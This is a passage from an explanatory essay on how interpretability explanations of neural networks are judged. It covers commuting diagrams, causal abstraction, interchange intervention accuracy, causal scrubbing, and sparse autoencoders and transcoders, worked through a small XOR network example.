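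This concedes much to Suárez, who mainly objected to defining representation without mentioning anyone's purposes. It leaves structuralism mainly as a claim about success. Chakravartty (2010), in *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation*, regards the two camps as complementary. Informational theories describe objective relations such as isomorphism, and functional theories describe what people do with representations.

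That division of labour suits interpretability. A research team decides which network its diagram is about, and people rarely dispute that decision. They do dispute whether the diagram is right, and a structural match is a plausible standard for that.

The Underground map still raises a difficulty, because the user's conclusions depend on a convention and not on shared features. The model ship raises a similar one. Nguyen and Frigg explain that the model has to make the same pattern of waves as the liner, so the shipbuilder divides the liner's speed by the square root of the ratio of their lengths. A model at 1:100 moves at a tenth of the liner's speed. To find the liner's wave-making resistance, the shipbuilder multiplies the model's by the cube of the ratio, here a million. Neither the model's speed nor its resistance resembles the liner's, but the conversions preserve how resistance depends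 on speed, so an account of modelling could drop resemblance and require only that the conversions fit together.

### Rosen's modelling relation

Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, built his account of modelling around such conversions. He starts with a natural system, in which events cause other events, and a formal system, or formalism, in which statements follow from other statements by rules of inference. The modeller encodes the state of the natural system into the formalism, applies the rules of inference, decodes the result into a prediction, and compares it with what the natural system did.

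Suppose a stone falls from rest for two seconds. A modeller encodes the time as t = 2, applies the rule d = 4.9·t² to get 19.6, and decodes this as "19.6 metres below the starting point". A tape measure shows where the stone actually was.

```
formalism:     t = 2   ───── infer ─────►   d = 19.6
                 ▲                              │
              encode                         decode
                 │                              ▼
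stone:        released  ── falls for 2 s ─►  19.6 m lower
```

Two routes lead from the bottom left to the bottom right. One is the fall itself, and the other goes up, across and down. If both always end in the same place, the diagram commutes, and Rosen calls the formalism a model of the natural system. Agreement at one time proves little, because the diagram has to commute for other times too. For a long enough fall it won't, because of air resistance. Rosen also stressed that the modeller has to supply the encoding and the decoding, since neither system does.

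The example of even and odd numbers is also a commuting diagram, with addition along the bottom and the rules for parities along the top. The one difference from Rosen's diagram, which matters for networks, is that the translation runs upwards on both sides. Decoding "odd" back into a number would be pointless, because infinitely many numbers are odd.

### The same diagram for a neural network

A neural network is an unusual natural system because it is already a piece of mathematics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that researchers can read its activations exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly, so encoding involves no measurement error. The modeller still has to choose the state map, a function that turns activations into values of the model's variables. Researchers usually write it as τ (tau).

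Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define an explanation of a network as a circuit together with such a map. The map assigns a group of neurons to each variable of a simpler algorithm, and turns every combination of their activations into one of the variable's possible values. Each value must correspond to at least one combination of activations, so that the algorithm has no values that the neurons could never express. The map is consistent if this diagram commutes for every variable:

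```
values of the      ──── algorithm ────►   value of the
variable's parents                        variable
       ▲                                      ▲
       │ τ                                    │ τ
       │                                      │
activations of     ───── network ─────►   activations of
the parents' neurons                      the variable's neurons
```

A variable's parents are the variables the algorithm calculates it from. Starting at the bottom left of the diagram, one can run the network and then translate the result, or translate first and then run the algorithm. If the map is consistent, both routes give the same value.

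Researchers in AI alignment have arrived at nearly the same condition under the name of locally consistent abstraction. They write it as an equation, which has to hold for every variable X in the model:

```
f_X ∘ τ = τ ∘ f_ΠX
```

Here f_X is the model's rule for calculating X from its parents. The symbol Π matches the model's variables with parts of the network, so ΠX is the part of the network that corresponds to X, and f_ΠX is the network's own computation of that part. The circle means "after", so the function on its right comes first. The left side therefore translates the parents' activations and applies the model's rule, and the right side runs the network for one step and translates the result. (Strictly, the two τs are different functions, because one acts on the parents' activations and the other on those of ΠX. The one on the left also ignores any activations that have no counterpart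 in the model.)

The state map has to leave the network's final output unchanged. Otherwise a map that turned every output into 0 would make a model that always outputs 0 look perfect.

The condition is local because each variable involves only a single step, but if every step commutes exactly, so does the whole computation. When a square commutes, translating from the network and computing with the model give the same value at its top right. That value is then one of the parents' values at the top left of the next square, so disagreement can't build up. A model that passes the test at every step on a set of inputs therefore has perfect fidelity on those inputs, but a model with perfect fidelity can still fail the test at some steps.

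### The XOR network as two logic gates

A reader who looks for familiar operations in the XOR network may notice that h1 is above zero when at least one input is 1, and h2 only when both are. This suggests a model with two logic gates, OR and AND, and the following state map, in which square brackets mean 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false:

```
OR  = [h1 > 0.5]
AND = [h2 > 0.5]
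```

The model calculates OR and AND from x1 and x2, and outputs 1 when OR is 1 and AND is 0. The network's output is the 0 or 1 that the user reads from y. There are three squares to check, one for each gate and one for the output.

| x1, x2 | h1 | OR, translated from h1 | OR, computed from inputs | h2 | AND, translated from h2 | AND, computed from inputs | Network's output | OR and not AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
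| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two OR columns agree in every row, as do the two AND columns and the last two columns, so all three squares commute on all four inputs. The state map for h1 sends both 1 and 2 to OR = 1, so it is not one to one.

The table does not settle the model's last rule, however. The rule "output 1 when OR and AND differ" also fits all four rows, because it disagrees with "OR and not AND" only when OR is 0 and AND is 1, which never happens on a real input. A researcher can still test that case by taking h1 from one input and h2 from another. With h1 = 0 from the input (0, 0) and h2 = 1 from (1, 1), the network computes y = 0 − 2·1 = −2, which the user reads as 0. The original rule also gives 0, but the new one gives 1. There are six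 ways to combine an h1 of 0, 1 or 2 with an h2 of 0 or 1. The original rule is right on all six, and the new one on five.

The result of a local check depends on where the parents' activations come from. If they all come from the same input, the check covers only states that the network normally reaches. Taking them from different inputs is a stricter test and a simple form of intervention.

Checking individual steps also helps to locate an error. Suppose the inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, and the model rounds each to 1 if it exceeds 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. For (0.4, 0.4), the network has h1 = 0.8, which translates as OR = 1, but the model rounds both inputs to 0 and computes OR = 0. If the inputs are spread evenly over the square, the OR step fails for an eighth of them and the AND step for another eighth. The last step works everywhere except along a single line. The model's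 overall fidelity is 75%, the same as the two-question decision tree's, but checking the steps shows that the error comes from how the model rounds the inputs, not from how it combines the gates.

Local checks can miss duplicated circuits. Suppose a network has two copies of a circuit and averages their results. On ordinary inputs the average equals the result of either copy, so a model that includes only one can pass. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the user wants a sufficient account of the output or a complete list of the mechanisms that produce it.

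A different problem is that small errors can grow. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, whose motion is chaotic, and a model performs the same simulation but rounds its numbers more coarsely. Each step of the model is almost right, but chaos magnifies the small errors, and after enough steps the two predicted positions are unrelated. The model describes the network's method well but predicts its output badly, which is the reverse of a good surrogate.

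### Does a network contain its own explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make explanatory faithfulness the goal of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that studies networks' internal workings. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to a network, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which amounts to fidelity.

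The definition rests on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network that has learned to handle new inputs contains an "ur-explanation", the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They also hold that each network's ur-explanation is unique. A researcher's extracted explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict for the model with two gates. On the input (1, 1), the model gives OR = 1, while h1 is 2. These values match only after a state map translates between them, and the definition doesn't mention one. Without a state map, the explanation that matches best is a record of every activation the network computes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this record the straightforward explanation. It exists for every network and every input, and is even a formal proof that the network gives that output,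 but they don't consider it a good explanation because it is neither short nor illuminating. If such records count as explanations, it is trivially true that networks contain explanations, so the claim is interesting only if it means that they contain compact ones.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were nowhere near the truth, so our best theories are probably approximately true. Networks also make accurate predictions about new cases, so their internal structures probably correspond to something real in the data. The argument also applies to the researcher's explanation of the network. If the explanation successfully predicts the activations at each layer, and those activations represent what the researcher thinks they do, it would be a strange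 coincidence if the explanation were not close to the network's own.

This is a reasonable argument for taking layer-by-layer success seriously. A model with several intermediate steps has many more chances to fail than a surrogate, which only has to get the output right. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite an explanation of a network trained on modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of clock faces) as one they might consider faithful in this sense. They acknowledge that other explanations do less well, and noticeably change the network's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation. Some networks may have memorised answers or rely on a collection of unreliable rules of thumb. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as a conjecture that people could understand the explanations inside a very capable network, and they offer no argument for it.

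Their claim of uniqueness is harder to defend. An explanation's success can show that it is close to the truth about a network without showing that no other explanation is equally close. In the XOR network, h1 can stand for OR, but it can also stand for the number of inputs that are 1. A model that uses this count, and outputs 1 when AND is 0 and the count is at least 1, commutes on the same four inputs and the same six combinations. The two models are compatible, since the count determines OR, but the model that uses the count is more precise. If greater precision always made an explanation better, the best explanation would again be the full record of activations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves endorse the saying that one can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision, which suggests at most one ur-explanation for each scale.

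Even at a single level of detail, a network may not have a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR perfectly, then searched it exhaustively for explanations in terms of logic gates. They found many circuits that could each compute XOR alone, and for a given circuit they found several sets of gates with consistent maps. These explanations had the same level of detail but described different algorithms. A defender of the ur-explanation could reply that consistency is too weak a standard and that a stricter one would leave only one explanation. The no-miracles argument does not provide that standard, because all these explanations succeed.

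## Matching under intervention: causal abstraction and its tests

A state map can be consistent on every ordinary input without determining which of several algorithms the network implements. In the XOR network, only combining h1 from one input with h2 from another could distinguish "OR and not AND" from "OR and AND differ". Causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a general standard, which a model meets if it still matches the network after someone changes the network partway through its computation.

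### Why watching a network is not enough

As the surrogates showed, matching outputs do not establish that two systems share a mechanism. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) discusses tests of "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people believe. A child passes such a test by reasoning about beliefs, but a language model might get the same score by recombining patterns from its training text.

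Observing the network's activations without changing them doesn't settle the matter either. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property of the input from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations carry the information, but the network may never use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments might reconstruct the word from the ripples, even though the information plays no role in how the pond behaves.

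Suppose an engineer adds a third hidden unit to the XOR network, h3 = max(0, x1 − x2), and gives it an output weight of zero. A probe on h3 can detect the input (1, 0) without error, yet h3 has no effect on y. We can see this from the zero weight in a network this small, but in a large one researchers have to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

Millière and Buckner connect this procedure with interventionism, the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stayed fixed. Raising h2 by 1 lowers y by 2, so h2 is a direct cause of y, but h3 is not.

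### Two causal models and a translation

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from other variables. An intervention replaces the rules for one or more variables with fixed values and leaves the other rules unchanged. A neural network is already a causal model. Its activations are the variables, the formulas that compute them are the rules, and overwriting an activation during a run is an intervention.

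Like the network, the model with two logic gates is a causal model. Its variables are x1, x2, OR, AND and the output. Asking whether it explains the network therefore means asking how a coarse causal model relates to a detailed one. Researchers studying weather patterns and brains had the same question, and the theory existed before it was applied to neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) builds on a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues published in 2017 and that Beckers and Halpern developed further in 2019.

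The definition uses the state map τ, now applied to all the activations at once, and a second map, ω (omega), which translates interventions, so that "set h1 to 2" becomes "set OR to 1". The model is an exact transformation of the network if this diagram commutes for every intervention that ω translates:

```
intervention on     ──── run the model ────►     state of
the model                                        the model
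       ▲                                             ▲
       │ ω                                           │ τ
       │                                             │
intervention on     ──── run the network ──►     state of
the network                                      the network
```

As an equation, for an intervention i,

```
τ(state of the network after i) = state of the model after ω(i)
```

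Supplying an input counts as an intervention on the input variables, so the condition also covers ordinary runs. The map ω must also preserve inclusion between interventions. If one intervention sets h1, and another sets h1 to the same value and also sets h2, the translation of the second must include the translation of the first.

The earlier consistency check compared one step at a time. In causal abstraction tests, the network runs to the end after the intervention, and later units may receive combinations of activations that no real input produces.

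An exact transformation places few limits on τ and ω. Constructive abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern introduced explicitly, is stricter. It assigns each variable of the model its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups. Neurons that correspond to nothing in the model go into a leftover group. Each of the other groups has its own map from its activations to the values of its variable, and these maps together determine both τ and ω. According to Geiger and colleagues, Beckers and Halpern gave examples of exact transformations that are not constructive.

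Any such assignment of neurons to variables breaks down into three operations: ignoring some neurons, merging several neurons into one variable, and merging several values into one. The model of the XOR network only merges values, because it treats both h1 = 1 and h1 = 2 as OR = 1. Geiger and colleagues relate merging to an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. If a bird has learned to peck at anything red, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson is misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too. Similarly, "the output is 1 because h1 is 2" would be too specific if h1 = 1 had the same effect.

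### Interchange interventions

The definition doesn't specify which interventions a model has to get right. If an engineer sets h1 to 3 and h2 to 1, the XOR network computes y = 3 − 2 = 1, which the user reads as 1. The state map turns these activations into OR = 1 and AND = 1, for which the model gives 0, so the model fails on this intervention. But h1 doesn't reach 3 on any of the four inputs, and it isn't clear that a model of the network should cover that case.

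The usual answer is to test only activations that some real input produces. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) repeats the argument that the input and the model together determine what such an activation means. For example, the input (1, 1) produces h1 = 2, and the model has OR = 1 for that input, so h1 = 2 has to mean OR = 1. Researchers therefore don't need to specify a state map for the hidden units in advance. If two inputs produce the same activation but give the variable different values, no state map exists and the abstraction fails.

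An interchange intervention takes an activation from a run on one input, the source, and puts it into a run on another, the base. For example, the source could be (1, 1) and the base (0, 0).

1. Run the network on (1, 1) and record h1 = 2.
2. Run it on (0, 0), where both hidden activations are 0, but overwrite h1 with 2. The hidden activations are now (2, 0), so y = 2 − 2·0 = 2, and the user reads this as 1.
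3. Do the same in the model. OR is 1 on the source and AND is 0 on the base, so the model's output is 1.

The two agree. This is a better test than an ordinary input because the correct output for both (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 0, so a model could not have predicted the 1 from the network's behaviour on either input.

The agreement depends on how the user reads y. On ordinary inputs y is always 0 or 1, and the value 2 appears only under intervention. Suppose the user reads y as 1 only when it lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and as 0 otherwise. The readings on all four inputs stay the same, but the user now reads 2 as 0, and the model's prediction fails. With this convention, h1 = 1 and h1 = 2 no longer have the same effect when h2 is 0, so the model should not have merged them.

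A test with only two possible outputs is also easy to pass by luck. The Stanford AI Lab uses an example with more possible outputs, a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers before adding the third, and that a particular hidden unit holds the partial sum. The base input is (1, 3, 5), with a partial sum of 4, and the source input is (4, 5, 6), with a partial sum of 9. If the hypothesis is right, copying that unit's activation from the source run into the base run should make the network output 9 + 5 = 14, which would be hard to get by accident.

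Many researchers call the same operation activation patching or causal tracing, and they often use it without a hypothesised algorithm. In the typical case, as Millière and Buckner describe it, a researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is", stores its activations, and then copies one of them into a run on "The capital of Germany is". If the output changes from "Berlin" to "Paris", the component carried information that the network uses, so the swap has located that information. A researcher who proposes an algorithm also makes a claim about what the rest of the network does with the information, and can check that claim only by predicting the result of each swap.

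### Interchange intervention accuracy

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the model give the same output. Like fidelity, it depends on a choice of distribution, here over combinations of base, source and variable. The XOR network has four possible bases, four possible sources and two hidden units, so there are 32 possible swaps of a single activation. The table compares three models that are all right on every ordinary input.

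| Model | Fidelity on the four inputs | IIA over 32 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 if OR and not AND | 100% | 100% |
| Output 1 if OR and AND differ | 100% | 94% |
| Output 1 if x1 and x2 differ | 100% | 56% |

In the third model, two variables hold copies of x1 and x2, and the test pairs them with h1 and h2. The model scores little better than chance. No other pairing with the hidden units would give a perfect score, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden activations, while the copy of x1 is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. This is evidence, which fidelity could not provide, that the network does not compute XOR by comparing its inputs.

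The choice of distribution matters here too. In eight of the 32 swaps, the base and the source are the same input, so nothing changes and all three models are right. On the other 24, the third model is right only ten times, or 42%. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and source were the same in every swap, IIA would measure only agreement in outputs. If the user reads y as 1 only between 0.5 and 1.5, the first model's IIA falls from 100% to 81%.

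IIA is also an average, so it can be high even when a model fails decisively. The second model fails on only two swaps, but only those two show what the network does when OR is 0 and AND is 1. Geiger and colleagues treat IIA as one of many possible measures of approximate abstraction, which differ in how they compare two states, weight the interventions and summarise the results. Beckers and others proposed using the largest error instead of the average, and by that measure the second model is as bad as the third.

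According to the Stanford AI Lab, a trained network can have perfect accuracy on a task but imperfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Researchers there have also turned the test into a training method called interchange intervention training. It trains the network on both ordinary examples and swaps, using the algorithm's output as the correct answer for each swap. The chosen algorithm can then explain the resulting network, but the method doesn't help explain a network that already exists.

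### Variables spread over many neurons

So far, each variable has had its own hidden unit. In trained networks, a neuron usually helps represent several things, and each thing is represented across many neurons. A test that swaps single neurons can therefore fail even when the network follows the algorithm exactly.

Geiger and colleagues give a small example, a network that computes whether x1 and x2 are both 1. Its two hidden units hold mixtures of the inputs:

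```
u1 =  0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2
u2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2
```

This is a rotation by 20 degrees. The output unit reverses the rotation, adds the two recovered inputs and outputs 1 if the sum is 2. If u1 holds x1, copying u1 from a run on the source input (1, 0) into a run on the base input (0, 1) should give x1 = 1 and x2 = 1, and so an output of 1. But with u1 from the source and u2 from the base, the sum is only 1.77 and the network outputs 0. If the researcher instead reverses the rotation, copies x1 from the source and rotates back, the sum is 2 and the output is 1, as predicted.

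Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a rotation of a trained network's activations by training, since nobody knows the right one in advance. The researcher picks a layer, an algorithm with an intermediate variable, and a number k of dimensions in which the variable might lie. For each pair of inputs, a base and a source, the program rotates the layer's activations on both, copies the first k coordinates from source to base, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's output closer to the algorithm's prediction. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed. A later version, boundless DAS, also learns the number of dimensions.

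Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious algorithm compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results. They first built a network by hand to follow this algorithm. With three shapes there are 81 inputs and more than half a million ways to combine a base with two sources, and the algorithm's output matched the network's for all of them. A reader can't see the algorithm in the weights of a network that learned the task from examples, but DAS can find a rotation under which the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of that network.

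Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits Wu and colleagues with making the approach practical for large language models. A high IIA after a long search for an alignment is weaker evidence than the same IIA for an alignment chosen beforehand. With no restriction on the translation, almost any algorithm can be made to fit the network. Several algorithms can also reach a perfect score on the same network.

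### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed a different test in 2022, called causal scrubbing. An interchange intervention changes a variable to test whether the output changes as the model predicts, whereas causal scrubbing makes only changes that should make no difference if the model is right.

In the model with OR and AND, the input (0, 1) gives OR = 1 and AND = 0. If OR is all that matters about h1, then h1 from any other input with OR = 1 should work just as well. The researcher may therefore replace h1 = 1 with the activation from (1, 0) or (1, 1), and take h2 from any input with AND = 0. With h1 from (1, 1) and h2 from (0, 0), the activations are again (2, 0) and the network still outputs 1. Any activation that the hypothesis leaves out may come from an input chosen at random. The hypothesis passes if the network performs as well after all these replacements as it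 did before.

Geiger and colleagues observe that this procedure uses the algorithm only to decide which inputs are interchangeable. It doesn't intervene on the algorithm or compare the algorithm's output with the network's.

The other peculiarity of causal scrubbing is that it unfolds the network's graph into a tree. In an ordinary graph, a component B may pass its activation to the output directly and also by way of another component, C. Both routes receive the same value. The tree has a separate copy of B for each route, and each copy can run on a different input:

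```
Graph                          Tree
input → B → output             input 1 → B (copy 1) → output
input → B → C → output         input 2 → B (copy 2) → C → output
input → C → output             input 3 → C → output
```

C is still a single component in the tree, with one connection from the second copy of B and another from the third input. Overwriting B and C in the graph can make the output depend on at most two inputs, because those two activations determine it. In the tree, the output can depend on three, so a researcher can test finer claims, such as that B matters to C but not directly to the output. However, the number of routes can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

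Causal scrubbing usually compares average performance before and after scrubbing, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In the XOR network, they cancel completely. If the researcher applies every permitted replacement equally often, the average value of y rises from 1 to 1.33 on both (0, 1) and (1, 0), and falls from 0 to −0.67 on (1, 1). The average over all four inputs is 0.5 both before and after, so comparing only that average would miss these changes.

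### Explanations that pass one test and fail another

Causal abstraction, IIA, causal scrubbing and the step-by-step consistency check all formalise roughly the same idea, but they do not accept the same explanations.

IIA and causal scrubbing test only outputs, so a model can pass even if it includes invented circuits that don't affect the output. For example, we could add a variable called NEITHER to the model of the XOR network with the idle third unit, h3. NEITHER is 1 when both inputs are 0, and the model is now meant to show that h3 holds NEITHER and that nothing uses it. Swapping h3 never changes the network's output and swapping NEITHER never changes the model's, so IIA is still 100%. Scrubbing h3 doesn't change the output either. But h3 doesn't hold NEITHER, because h3 is 0 on both (0, 0) and (0, 1), while NEITHER is 1 on the first and 0 on the second, so no state map can translate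 h3 into NEITHER. Full causal abstraction and the step-by-step check both rule the model out. If a network's output is constant, any account of its hidden layers would get a perfect IIA.

Another kind of bad explanation passes only causal scrubbing. Under scrubbing, the model that compares x1 with x2 does badly, with the network keeping the right output in only 56% of cases. Suppose we change the model so that each hidden unit passes on the entire input, and the last step takes x1 from the first copy and x2 from the second and compares them. This model explains less, because all its computation happens in the last step, yet its score under causal scrubbing rises to 100%. Two inputs are interchangeable only if they agree on every value in the model, and these values are now the inputs themselves. Each activation can therefore be replaced only with itself, so the test never changes anything.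 IIA remains at 56%, because interchange interventions do mix different inputs.

Suppose a network computes the same result in two duplicate circuits and averages their outputs. On ordinary inputs, the step-by-step check can miss one of the circuits. An interchange intervention reveals the omission, because replacing one circuit's output moves the average only halfway to the new value.

| Faulty explanation | Step-by-step check | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Full causal abstraction |
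|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a circuit that never reaches the output | fails | passes | passes | fails |
| Merely carries the input along | fails | fails | passes | fails |
| Leaves out one of two duplicate circuits | passes | fails | fails | fails |

These results also depend on making several swaps at once, which early versions of the interchange test did not allow. Suppose a network has three copies of a circuit and outputs the majority result. Replacing any one copy's result never changes the output, so a model in which the copies have no influence on the output would pass a test that makes one swap at a time. Replacing two results at once can change the output, so the model would fail a test that allows this.

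Full causal abstraction is the strictest test in the table, but an explanation can pass it and still fail causal scrubbing, because the tree allows combinations of inputs that the ordinary graph does not. A researcher could require an explanation to pass every test, though not every purpose requires this. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour by deleting the circuit responsible does need to know about any second copy of that circuit.

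### What a middling score means

Real networks seldom reach an IIA of 100%, and intermediate scores are hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an algorithm that correctly predicts the result of 70% of swaps is mostly right or completely misleading. Their experiments show how such scores can arise. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers, X, Y and Z, each from 1 to 10, until it made no errors. They then used DAS to look in each of its 12 layers for the separate numbers, the sum of each pair and the total.

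In the first four layers, they could locate X, Y and Z separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In between, the scores changed gradually, and no partial algorithm was fully accurate. The sum X + Y scored higher than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y. The total scored 100% at every layer, but when the total is the model's only intermediate variable, this shows only that each layer contains enough information to determine the answer.

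Pîslar and colleagues took the gradual change to mean that a layer can be at different stages of the calculation for different inputs, so they combined the partial algorithms. A combined model might represent the network as having already added X and Y for some inputs and still keeping Y separate for others. They assigned inputs that fit none of the partial algorithms to the trivial model, which contains only the total.

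To divide up the inputs, they tested every pair in both directions and recorded how often each partial algorithm was right. For each algorithm, a program then collected the largest group of inputs it could while keeping the IIA within the group above a chosen threshold. They define the strength of a hypothesis as the share of inputs not assigned to the trivial model. Assigning every input to the trivial model always gives perfect faithfulness, but the strength is then zero.

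They measured the trade-off on the addition task and on a second task with 64 logical formulas, such as "not (not X and Y)". On the formulas, no partial algorithm alone covered more than about half the inputs at an IIA of 100%, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. At a threshold of 80%, combining algorithms had no advantage because each one alone already covered every input. For addition, combining also gave stronger hypotheses at thresholds of 90% and above.

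The gain is real, but part of it comes from the method. The program chose the groups using the same swaps that determine the score, and the score ignores swaps between inputs in different groups. The groups are also just lists of inputs. Unless someone can say what the inputs in a group have in common, the combined model shows when the network uses each algorithm but not why.

Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, try to fill this gap. They trained GPT-2 small to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are simple comparisons between parts of the input, each true half the time. They then looked for a representation of the final answer in the middle of the network. In one place, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of about 78%.

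They sorted the inputs into a group within which almost all swaps succeeded and a group with the rest, instead of accepting or rejecting the hypothesis on its overall score of 78%. In nearly all the inputs of the first group, "A and B" was false. The answer for such inputs is simply C, so an activation that holds only C looks the same as one that holds the answer. A short calculation supports the reading that the activation held only C. If it did, swaps between random inputs would match the hypothesis 81% of the time, close to the observed 78%. The hypothesis was wrong about what the activation represents, though right about most of its effects.

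Li and colleagues then trained a classifier to predict the group of a new input, which confirmed that the groups differed in whether "A and B" is true. They added this as a variable, ran DAS again and found a nearly perfect match for it elsewhere in the network. They also found A by repeating the procedure. They could recognise the missing variable from the groups because they had written the formula themselves. In a network trained on ordinary text, someone would first have to think of the missing variable.

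## Exchanging parts of the network for readable ones

A test of causal abstraction starts from a proposed algorithm, but for a network trained on ordinary text, nobody may know which variables to propose. Replacement models learn variables in training instead. Researchers train readable parts to imitate parts of the network, swap them into a copy of the network, and run it.

### Sparse autoencoders

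Individual neurons would be the obvious parts to study, but most of them help to represent several things at once. The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo this. It is a small extra network that encodes a layer's activations x as a much longer list z of feature activations, keeps only a few of these above zero, and reconstructs x from them:

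```
z = max(0, W_enc·x + b)
x̂ = W_dec·z + c
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(|z1| + |z2| + …)
```

The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active features, while λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. (Readable labels alone prove little, since sparse autoencoders also find readable features in networks with random weights.)

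The hidden layer of the XOR network produces only three pairs (h1, h2): (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). Two features are enough to reconstruct them:

```
A = max(0, h1 − 2·h2)
B = h2
(h1, h2) = A·(1, 0) + B·(2, 1)
```

Feature A is active when exactly one input is 1, and feature B when both are. At most one feature is active at a time, although both neurons are active on (1, 1). However, to obtain A, the encoder has to compute h1 − 2·h2, the subtraction that the network's output unit performs in the next step. The autoencoder correctly describes what the hidden layer contains, but it doesn't show which steps the network itself carries out.

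### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same design but predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, so the first term of the loss becomes ‖ŷ − MLP(x)‖². An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network with one hidden layer, like the XOR network. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Its MLPs process each position separately and, like the attention heads, add their results to the stream.

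Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain why replacing an MLP with a transcoder helps with circuit analysis. A sparse autoencoder feature combines many neurons, each with its own non-linearity, so its effect through an MLP is hard to trace. A transcoder bypasses those neurons. In language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, its features were about as sparse, faithful and readable as an autoencoder's.

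But a transcoder can be wrong in a way that an autoencoder cannot, because it models a computation, and a different computation may give the same results (Olah, 2025, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*). For example, a transcoder could reproduce the XOR network's output by adding the features f1 = max(0, x1 − x2) and f2 = max(0, x2 − x1), even if the network computes it differently.

| x1, x2 | h1, h2 | Network's y | f1, f2 | Transcoder's output |
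|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

On these four inputs, the transcoder's outputs match the network's exactly and its features are less active than the network's neurons, so its loss is lower than that of a perfect copy of the network's hidden units. But the transcoder compares the two input values, which the network never does, and on inputs spread over the whole square the transcoder and the network agree only half the time.

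### Anthropic's replacement model

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of a language model at once. They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

```
features at layer l:     a_l = JumpReLU(W_enc,l · x_l)
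predicted MLP output:    ŷ_l = sum over layers k ≤ l of  W_dec,k→l · a_k
```

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The loss is the sum of the squared errors at every layer, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off for strong activations, so it roughly measures how many features are active. Similar features often recur in successive layers, and a cross-layer transcoder can represent them as one feature. In one example, this shortened the average path between the prompt and the output from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

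The full replacement model runs without help from the original. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, about 88 of them active per token (a word or piece of a word). The replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

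The rate, like any measure of fidelity, depends on the prompts. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), the replacement for a network with 0.6 billion parameters agreed with it on 98.7% of tokens from the paper's own prompts. The rate also depends on how much of the network researchers replace, because each layer passes its errors on to the next. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that image networks stayed close to their original performance when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but did worse when transcoders replaced every layer for all parts of the image.

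### What the error terms supply

Ameisen and colleagues wanted to explain the original network, so for each prompt they built a local replacement model that matches the network exactly on that prompt. They ran the original on the prompt, recorded the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and added this difference back as a constant called the error term. They also froze the attention patterns, which determine how much each head takes from each position, and the factors by which the network rescales its activations.

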